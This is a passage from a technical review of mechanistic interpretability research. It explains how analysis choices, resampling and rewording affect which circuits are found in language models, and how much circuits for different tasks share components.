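Other academic studies from 2026 use much smaller models. Li and Subramani, Gao and Gao, and Yin and colleagues studied models of at most nine billion parameters. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small and three models of three to four billion parameters. They examined how a model predicts whether a living agent or a thing should come next. For instance, a person should follow "The victim was examined by the", while a thing more naturally follows "The victim was blinded by the". They used EAP-IG to search for circuits and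 selected the smallest one in each model that reached 85% faithfulness.

The circuit in Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B needed only 1.74% of the model's edges, while those in the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Even 1.74% is about 12,000 edges, because Qwen 3 4B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each. This estimate counts the query, key and value connections between two components as one edge.

The most important components in all four models were mostly MLP blocks, spread from the first layer to the later ones, and attention heads mattered much less. This makes the circuits harder to explain than the one for IOI. A researcher can at least see which words an attention head draws on by looking at its attention weights, but an MLP block has no equivalent, so a high score shows only that the block matters. To find out what it computes, a researcher would have to divide it into neurons or features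 and interpret those.

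## How analysis choices set a circuit's boundary

Punzo and colleagues selected the smallest circuit in each model that reached 85% faithfulness. A target of 75% or 95% would have given smaller or larger circuits, and no property of the models makes 85% the right target. Every search involves a choice like this, because patching and attribution only score the edges, and researchers must then decide which ones to include in the circuit.

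### Ten edges and three circuits

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.00 on some task and only ten edges contribute to it. The table gives the drop in logit difference from ablating each edge. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the effects are additive.

| Edge | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

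The effects get smaller gradually, with no obvious gap where the circuit should end. An analyst could defend any of these rules:

| Rule | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every edge worth at least 10% of the total (0.40) | A to D | 75% |
| Keep the fewest edges that reach 85% faithfulness | A to F | 89% |
| Keep every edge worth at least 2% of the total (0.08) | A to I | 98.5% |

The 85% target comes from Punzo and colleagues, and the 2% cutoff is the one Wang and colleagues used for backup heads. The smallest and largest circuits have a Jaccard index of only 4/9, or 44%, even though all three analysts agree on every measurement.

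This kind of disagreement is easy to fix because the three circuits are nested. An analyst can publish the whole ranked list and let readers apply any threshold. Other choices change the effects themselves and therefore the ranking, so two analysts with the same threshold can end up with circuits that each contain edges the other lacks. Near the threshold, even small changes in the effects can alter which edges are included. If a new set of prompts puts I at 0.07 and J at 0.09, the 2% rule drops I and adds J.

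### The kind of ablation and the metric

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then remeasured the faithfulness of the IOI circuit under different methods. Wang and colleagues had obtained their figure of 87% by mean-ablating whole heads and treating each token position separately.

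| Change in method | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use interchange ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts, instead of dividing one average by the other | Much higher |

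A score over 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues find this particularly worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges, so ablating edges is the closest test of what they proposed. Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had used a different test.

The choice of ablation can decide whether an edge belongs to a circuit. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly how the transformer works. One such program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. An attention head in this model receives an edge from the input but uses only the token positions from it. Positions are the same in every prompt, so interchange ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, and the edge appears to do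 nothing. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the model fail.

Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but the search algorithms they tested used interchange ablation and so seemed to make a mistake. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and adapted two of the three algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. For IOI, researchers who use zero ablation are looking for a circuit that also works out that a name should come next, while those who use mean ablation are looking for the part that chooses between the names. Both circuits can be correct if researchers state which task they mean.

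Some differences are harder to explain in this way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran seven versions of edge attribution patching on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On the Greater-Than task, six of the seven circuits were about equally good, with predictions that differed from the full model's on 19% or 20% of prompts. Two of these six were both found with EAP-IG, yet their reported overlap implies that they shared only three edges. One had 28 edges and was found using mean ablation and scores summed over prompts. The other had 10 edges and was found using interchange ablation and median scores.

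The circuits for IOI overlapped just as little in some cases, but they had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. They explain so little of the behaviour that they are poor evidence about where a good circuit would end.

### A new sample of prompts

An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured edges' effects in GPT-2 small with exact patching, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average. With estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the approximation adds noise to the real variation between prompts.

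Averaging an edge's effect over more prompts should make the estimate more precise. If the standard deviation across prompts equals the average effect, the standard error is 10% of the average with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. But even with 1,000 prompts, an edge whose effect is within 3% of the threshold can easily end up on either side of it, and a large model may have many such edges.

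To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and used each one to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so many of them matched the model poorly.

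Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, call this resampling variance and trace part of it to how EAP-IG calculates its scores. Suppose the input moves from the corrupted to the clean prompt in K small steps. Let a_k be an activation after k steps and g_k the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, a_K − a_0, by the average gradient. This gives every step equal weight, although the activation may barely move in some steps and move a lot in others. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs in that step:

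CEAP score = Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k), for k = 0, …, K − 1

Suppose the activation rises by 0.1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0.5. If the gradient stays constant within each step, the true effect is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG gives 1 × 1.25 = 1.25, almost twice as much.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, their scoring rule, CEAP, always ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching would, and that EAP-IG does not. The guarantee does not extend to branches that interact, as they often do in a transformer. They also tested four models on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. Overall, CEAP circuits from different prompt sets overlapped at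 least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and sometimes more, with similar faithfulness. This kind of variance is worth reducing because it comes from the measurement, and a better estimate removes some of it.

### Changes in wording

Circuits can also change when the same task is worded differently, which Wu and colleagues call rephrasing variance. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written from several templates, and compared the circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges between groups.

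Méloux and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Méloux and colleagues built their circuits from scores averaged over a whole dataset, which smooths out differences between prompts, and they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts.

IOI has a clear division of this kind. In half the usual sentences, the right answer is the first name mentioned, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the other half, it is the second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Researchers call these two forms ABBA and BABA, after the order of the names.

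*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using prompts that covered both name orders and 15 different wordings. Its method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it looks for the earlier outputs that make the head attend to a particular token, removing the most important ones until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads that produced those outputs.

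In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for ABBA and another for BABA, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. The same task can therefore divide differently in different models.

Some heads appear in both of GPT-2 small's groups but receive different information in each. Name Mover Head 9.9, for example, copies the answer in both. According to Franco and colleagues, four earlier heads in the BABA example mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark. This would not work for ABBA, where the answer comes first, and there the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers treat them as suggestive. Still, the split fits Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that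 the published IOI circuit was consistently more faithful on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts.

Averaging over ABBA and BABA prompts would make the circuit more stable but could hide differences in which edges they use. Suppose edge X has an effect of 1.0 on ABBA prompts and none on BABA prompts, and edge Y has the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, both edges average 0.5. With enough prompts, every new sample gives the same circuit, containing both X and Y, although the model never needs both for the same prompt. If 95% of the prompts are ABBA, the average for Y falls to 0.05, and a threshold of 0.08 removes it. Analysts should therefore reduce variance within each kind of prompt before deciding whether to combine them.

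Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can appear in an unlimited number of templates. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding one impossible. This stronger claim does not follow from the experiments, since a model could still use only a few circuits for an unlimited number of templates. In GPT-2 small, 15 wordings of the IOI task produced two main groups.

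Wu and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to predict which templates will share a circuit, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use circuits to change a model's behaviour. In one test, they took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, where it promoted singular verbs.

### Very bad scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can do badly on individual prompts. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average, since very high and very low scores can cancel out in the average.

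Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme scores are mostly harmless. They define a model's behaviour Q as the change in the metric when the corrupted prompt is replaced by the clean one, and measure

unfaithfulness = | 1 − Q_circuit / Q_model |

so that 0 is a perfect score. If Q is 0.80 for the model and 0.60 for the circuit, unfaithfulness is 0.25. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, the difference is still 0.20, but unfaithfulness is 20. The score becomes huge because the model hardly shows the behaviour on that prompt.

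This matches their measurements for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts with the worst scores usually had a Q close to zero, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts.

Dividing by a small number is only part of the explanation, because a good circuit's Q should shrink along with the model's. Wu and colleagues found that it doesn't shrink in proportion. When the behaviour is weaker, the most important edges lose much of their effect while the many unimportant ones change little, which they call selective contribution scaling. For example, suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 3.0 on one prompt and those outside it contribute 0.5, so the circuit misses 14% of the total. On a prompt with weaker behaviour, they might contribute 0.6 and 0.4, so a circuit of the same size would miss 40%.

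The difference between the circuit's output and the model's is therefore a better guide for choosing worst-case prompts than the faithfulness percentage, because the model shows little behaviour to explain on many of the prompts with the worst percentages. Wu and colleagues also suggest judging a circuit more leniently on prompts where the model's behaviour is weak. But their explanation mainly covers the extreme scores, and the wide range in the middle half of Miller and colleagues' results could still reflect real differences between the circuit and the model.

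### Token positions

Most automatic methods give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this can go wrong in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, the total is only 5, so a search may discard it. An edge that scores 15 at each of ten positions totals 150 and ranks above one that scores 100 at a single crucial position.

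They measured both errors for IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking all the edges twice, once with a method that allows the error and once with one that does not. Letting positive and negative scores cancel changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while using the same method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. The top 1% contains about 325 edges, so each error affects more than 50 of them.

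Haklay and colleagues therefore extended edge attribution patching to score each edge separately at each position, including the connections that attention uses to move information between positions. On the Greater-Than task, the new circuits were about as faithful as the old ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges, counting an edge once for each position where it is active.

This requires matching up positions across prompts of different lengths. The researchers use a schema that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled parts. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject. Either a person or a language model can write the schema, and the way it divides the prompts affects the result. For Greater-Than, one automatically written schema treated all four digits of the starting year as a single part. Small circuits found with it were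 less faithful than those found with a schema that separated the century from the last two digits, which the model has to compare. Scoring positions separately avoids the two errors, but it also requires the analyst to choose a schema.

### Changing everything at once

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) combined many of these choices in one experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small. It varied the search method, the kind of ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. For the rest, no circuit was acceptable under the threshold rule.

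The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their edges in common. Much of this low overlap comes from differences in size, since 2,492 circuits had 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit still has an overlap of only 0.1%. Based on a calculation from the sizes in the paper, about 47% of all pairs could not have had an overlap above 4% even if one circuit had contained the other. The low median is therefore strong evidence that reasonable choices lead to circuits of very different sizes, but weaker evidence that they lead to different parts of the model.

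Mahale also asked whether the circuits would lead to different explanations. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work, and circuits might one day serve as evidence. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the circuit is spread. The statements differed for 73.2% of circuit pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour is located in the early layers, and the next most common, at 28.5%, was that it is located in the late layers.

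Agreeing on a single choice would not solve the problem. Fixing the metric helped most, but 59.4% of pairs still differed. Mahale relates this to the case for common standards made by MIB, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Size again accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only the layers of equal-sized circuits, 27.1% of pairs differed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. That 27.1% is an average across sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same statement, while at each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed.

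One possible reply is that the circuits are different but equivalent versions of the same mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits gave correct answers on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits with their levels of accuracy would agree on about 59.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

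κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

Interchangeable circuits would have a kappa close to 1, so Mahale concludes that these are not interchangeable. For the least accurate circuits, the low kappa is weak evidence of different mechanisms. They were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as random guessing between the two names, and random guesses do not agree beyond chance. The accurate circuits provide better evidence. Accuracy reached 95%, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so even good circuits made their few mistakes on different prompts. The study covers only one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M.

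### Statistical tests of published circuits

Once these choices have been made, the resulting circuit can be judged with tests by Shi and colleagues, some of which the IOI circuit failed. They applied the strict tests to six circuits, checking whether the circuit performs as well as the full model (equivalence), whether removing the circuit leaves scores unrelated to the full model's (independence) and whether every edge matters (minimality).

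| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled programs show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The induction and documentation circuits come from very small transformers, and the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. The Greater-Than circuit was especially far from minimal, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half its edges without making it less faithful.

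The circuits also differed on the lenient tests. The induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model, while the Greater-Than and IOI circuits beat even those containing 90%. A large random circuit is more likely to include the right edges by chance in a small model, so this difference doesn't make the Greater-Than and IOI circuits better.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear evidence of a problem. A bad circuit could pass if there are too few prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The tests also have thresholds. The equivalence test allows the circuit to outscore the model on 40% to 60% of prompts, and the minimality test requires an edge to matter more than 90% of irrelevant edges do. But these thresholds are explicit, so other researchers can repeat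 the tests with different ones.

### Membership as a matter of degree

Since no single threshold is correct, researchers can report results for many. Haklay and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size instead of giving a single value. For the ten-edge example, the plot would show 30% with one edge, 75% with four, 89% with six and 98.5% with nine. Readers can then see how much each additional edge contributes, and can compare two search methods across a range of sizes instead of at one size that might favor either method.

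These plots can be very uneven for single prompts. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt on which a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 but larger circuits reached about 80, so an analyst who stopped at 31 edges would have got a good score by luck. Wu and colleagues suggest a pessimistic version of the score, which gives the worst result at the chosen size or any larger one, so a circuit scores well only if the larger circuits do too.

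Researchers can also report how often each edge appears when they repeat the search. Méloux and colleagues propose describing a distribution over possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one, and their bootstrap circuits are a first approximation to it. Suppose that in the ten-edge example, each measured effect varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the threshold is 0.08. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the edges would appear this often:

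| Edge | A to G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.18 or more | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Share of samples in which the edge is in the circuit | over 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |

This is more informative than a list of nine edges or an average overlap, because it shows that seven edges are secure and that edges I and J are doubtful. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples. The example would pass with an average of about 0.89, even though edge I is missing from more than a third of the samples.

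High recurrence does not prove that an edge matters, because resampling reveals random error but not systematic error. Systematic error can also hide an edge that matters. If EAP underestimates an edge because attention is saturated, the edge may be missing from all 100 circuits. An edge that appears in half the samples may have an effect close to the threshold, so that noise decides whether it is included, or it may matter only for ABBA prompts in a dataset whose mix of prompts varies. Repeating the search with several methods, and separately for each kind of prompt, would help to distinguish these cases.

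Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, keeps every edge instead of applying a threshold. The resulting "soft circuit" assigns each edge the average change in performance when that edge is ablated. To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the edges in each and calculates the correlation between the rankings. This uses information about every edge, but the many unimportant edges also affect the result.

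Sun used this to study how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. There are 64 combinations of lengths, and each has its own soft circuit. When Sun grouped circuits with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families. One family contained problems in which the first number was longer, and another contained those in which the second was longer. Swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. But the number of families depends on the correlation required. At 0.4 there was only one, and as the requirement approached 1, every combination became its own family. Analysts using soft circuits don't have to decide which edges to include, but they still have to choose a threshold to say whether two circuits are the same.

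## Components shared between circuits for different tasks

Researchers have to compare circuits for different tasks to learn whether a model reuses the same components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled every task separately, having a circuit for each would be no better than having the whole model. Shared components could therefore help, because an explanation worked out for one task might carry over to another. But if the same components appear in every circuit, finding them in one reveals little about how the model performs that particular task.

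### Copying names and copying colours

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. The two tasks differ in wording and grammar, but both require the model to pick one item from a short list and copy it.

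The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of attention heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with mover heads that copy the answer. They differ mainly in the middle. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, content gatherer heads attend to the object in the question and steer the mover heads towards its colour.

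A shared head might still function differently in the two tasks, so the researchers tested whether the missing part of the IOI mechanism would work on colours. GPT-2 Medium always output one of the three colours, but it output the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but divided their attention among all the colours, so they didn't steer the mover heads towards the right one. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the change introduced no new errors.

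Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers used their own knowledge of which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing the inhibition heads alone provides better evidence. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and, as expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link between the two groups of heads therefore works on colours as well as names, even though the model uses it poorly without intervention.

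The overlap was much lower for less similar tasks. Of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit, 3 were also in the IOI circuit and 4 in the Colored Objects circuit. Of the 16 components in a circuit for naming capital cities, 4 were in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. These figures probably understate the sharing, because the searches for the IOI and Colored Objects circuits covered only attention heads, and nine components in each of the other two circuits are MLP blocks, which therefore could not match. Among attention heads alone, the overlap is 3 or 4 out of 9 for Greater-Than and 4 out of 7 for capital cities.

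Circuits for two tasks can share a procedure even if they have few important heads in common. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for IOI and Colored Objects in larger models and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL did the same kind of copying, or its reverse, on both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so it may use different ones for different tasks.

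### Continuing sequences and editing strings

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies more obviously related tasks. GPT-2 small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months. For example, if a prompt said that three people were born in February, March and April, the model should predict May for the next person. The circuits for all three tasks shared several components that seemed to have the same roles in each. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 passes this information to the end of the prompt, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes the one after it. MLP 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next member, and removing it lowered performance by more than 90%.

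Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Meta's Llama-2-7B and tested whether these heads also matter for arithmetic. When they removed the heads of any one sequence circuit, the model failed on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. When they removed randomly chosen heads, it failed on only 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. They conclude that sequence continuation and arithmetic share circuits. The comparison with random heads shows that the circuit heads are unusually important, but the test prompts all involved numbers or sequences, and the result would have been the same if the model needed these heads for every kind of prompt.

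Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, had more control over how their tasks were related. They trained a model with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating and reversing them. They found a circuit of individual activations for each operation by training a mask, much as Edge Pruning does for edges. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90% accuracy, but the circuit for copying could not repeat one. This makes sense, since repeating a string includes copying it.

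The amount of overlap was a poor guide to such relationships. The circuits for copying and repeating have a Jaccard index of only 0.27. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols have a higher index, 0.42, yet the reversing circuit got just 1% of swaps right. Hanna and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where the circuits for capital cities and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital cities, but the capital-city circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference.

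Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits using set operations. The union of two circuits keeps every activation that belongs to either one and replaces the rest with averages. One union could perform the echo operation, which neither of the original circuits could do. Echo copies a string and repeats its last symbol, so A B C becomes A B C C.

| Circuit | Accuracy on repeat | Accuracy on reverse | Accuracy on echo |
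|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 86% | 12% | 6% |
| Reverse | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Union of the two | 69% | 10% | 78% |

If the two circuits were self-contained modules, their union should have kept both original abilities, but it almost completely lost the ability to reverse. This counts against explaining its new ability, echo, as a combination of the circuits' functions, in which the union copies the string, as the repeat circuit would, and then adds the last symbol, with which a reversal begins. The union may be able to echo because the full model had already learned to, and the union keeps more of that model than either circuit does. Its size works out at about 28% of all activations, while the circuit found for echo needs only 15%. Attributing the new ability to the combination of functions would require showing that adding the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit doesn't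 help as much.

### How to measure consistency and specificity

Related tasks may share components because they share a procedure, or because the model needs those components for every task. To distinguish these explanations, Li and Subramani included unrelated tasks. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They searched for circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, first using attention heads and MLP blocks as units, then individual MLP neurons.

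Li and Subramani build a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the K% of units with the highest scores. The consensus circuit for the task contains every unit that appears in at least P% of these prompt circuits. In the main results, K is 10 and P is 50. They measure consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, and they call this measure "reuse."

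For example, suppose that four prompts have these circuits:

| Prompt | Circuit | Share in the consensus circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 4/4 |
| 2 | a, b, c, e | 3/4 |
| 3 | a, b, d, f | 3/4 |
| 4 | a, c, g, h | 2/4 |

Units a, b, c and d each appear in at least two of the four circuits, so they form the consensus at P = 50%. Reuse is the average of the last column, which is 75%. If P were 100%, only unit a would qualify, and reuse would fall to 25%.

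Consistent units may still be unimportant, so Li and Subramani remove the consensus circuit by zero ablation and compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

Suppose the full model in the example is right 90% of the time, 72% without the random set, and 18% without the circuit. Necessity is then (72 − 18)/90 = 0.60, so the circuit matters much more than the random set.

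It might matter just as much for other tasks, however. The specificity gap compares the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit with the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop from own circuit − average drop from other tasks' circuits

In the example, removing the task's own circuit lowers the score by 90 − 18 = 72 points. If removing another task's circuit lowers it by 71 points on average, the gap is 1 point. The circuit passes the necessity test, but removing almost any other task's circuit would have given the same result.

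### Consistent components and specific neurons

The results differ sharply between the two kinds of unit.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent across a task's prompts but hardly specific to that task. Under EAP-IG, nearly 90% of a typical prompt's circuit recurs across the task, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. In neuron circuits, few neurons recur from prompt to prompt, but removing those that do harms their own task much more than others. The contrast also appears with mean ablation, where the gap between same-task and cross-task harm under EAP-IG is 1.6 points for components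 and 36.1 for neurons.

Some results differ from the averages. Necessity was low for the logic task with both kinds of unit, and removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on that task. RelP's gap of 5.4 points for components comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points each. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Removing RelP's component circuits also did little more damage than removing random sets, so there was little task-specific damage to find.

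Consistency across prompts also changes during training. Early in the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published training checkpoints, 44% to 67% of a prompt's component circuit recurred in at least 95% of prompts. For most of the remaining training, that figure was below 26%.

### Why the component circuits look alike

The component circuits that EAP-IG finds for two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two random sets that each contain 10% of a model's components would have an index of about 0.05. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an index of only 0.23, so changing the search method alters the list of components more than changing the task does. The overlap between tasks partly reflects which components the method favours, so it doesn't directly measure how the model organises its tasks.

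EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks, and the models have few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 26, and a typical EAP-IG circuit for one prompt contains 20 to 24 of them. If two circuits each contain 24 of the 26 blocks, the Jaccard index between their sets of blocks must be at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. The overlap is lower in the Llama and Qwen models, where the average circuit sizes imply an index of roughly 0.35 to 0.45. The specificity gap is still close to zero in those models, so the high overlap in Gemma doesn't explain the main finding.

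The MLP blocks probably account for much of it, though. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, and the circuits for the other tasks contain more than half of them. Removing that many blocks would damage almost any task. The large number of MLP blocks in the circuits also makes the necessity scores harder to interpret. Li and Subramani intended the random set to have as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but they drew it from components outside the circuit, and for addition in Llama-3.2-3B those included no MLP blocks. A high necessity score may therefore partly mean that MLP blocks matter more than attention heads.

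The researchers also separated the components shared by each pair of circuits from those exclusive to one task. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing a task's exclusive components generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components, when removed, reduced the model's accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by an average of 25%. A component circuit can therefore be at least partly specific to its task, though most of these were not.

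In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the beginning-of-text marker. Researchers call such a head an attention sink and often take this pattern as a sign that the head is doing little. Head 15.18 attends mostly to the body of the prompt, with much of its attention on the digits in addition, the truth values in the logic task and the names in IOI. Head 9.21 attends to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. Heads 15.18 and 9.21 therefore seem to be general-purpose components that collect relevant information on several tasks.

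### A shared procedure, general machinery or a coarse unit

Circuits for different tasks could share components for at least three reasons. The tasks may share a procedure, such as choosing one item from a list and copying it. The components may do work that every task needs, such as turning words into a form that later layers can use. Or a component may contain separate mechanisms for different tasks that look like one because the search treats the component as a single unit. Superposition could produce this last kind of sharing, but so could the size of an MLP block, which has more than 9,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B.

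Choosing between these explanations requires experiments, because the same overlap is consistent with all of them. If two tasks share a procedure, an intervention based on the circuit for one should have the predicted effect on the other, as intervening on the inhibition heads did in Colored Objects. Removing the shared part should also do less harm to tasks that don't use the procedure. If the shared part is general machinery, removing it should harm unrelated tasks too. If the unit is too coarse, dividing it should reveal smaller parts that matter for one task but not another.

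The neuron results fit the last explanation best. The component circuits share many MLP blocks, but the neurons that consistently matter within those blocks differ by task. Some of the low overlap between neuron circuits is due to their different sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons and the one for CopyColors about 6,900, so their Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.025. The ablations are better evidence. Removing the small ARC Challenge circuit cut the model's accuracy on that task by at least half, while removing the circuits for the other tasks, which average about 2,600 neurons, reduced that accuracy much less.

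General-purpose components could still explain part of the sharing. A block that prepares every word for later layers might use different neurons for different words. The neurons it used would then vary within a task and differ between tasks, even though the block did the same kind of job throughout. The very low reuse of neurons is consistent with this. Li and Subramani leave open whether overlap reflects a weakness of circuit discovery or an efficient reuse of components that might help the model generalise.

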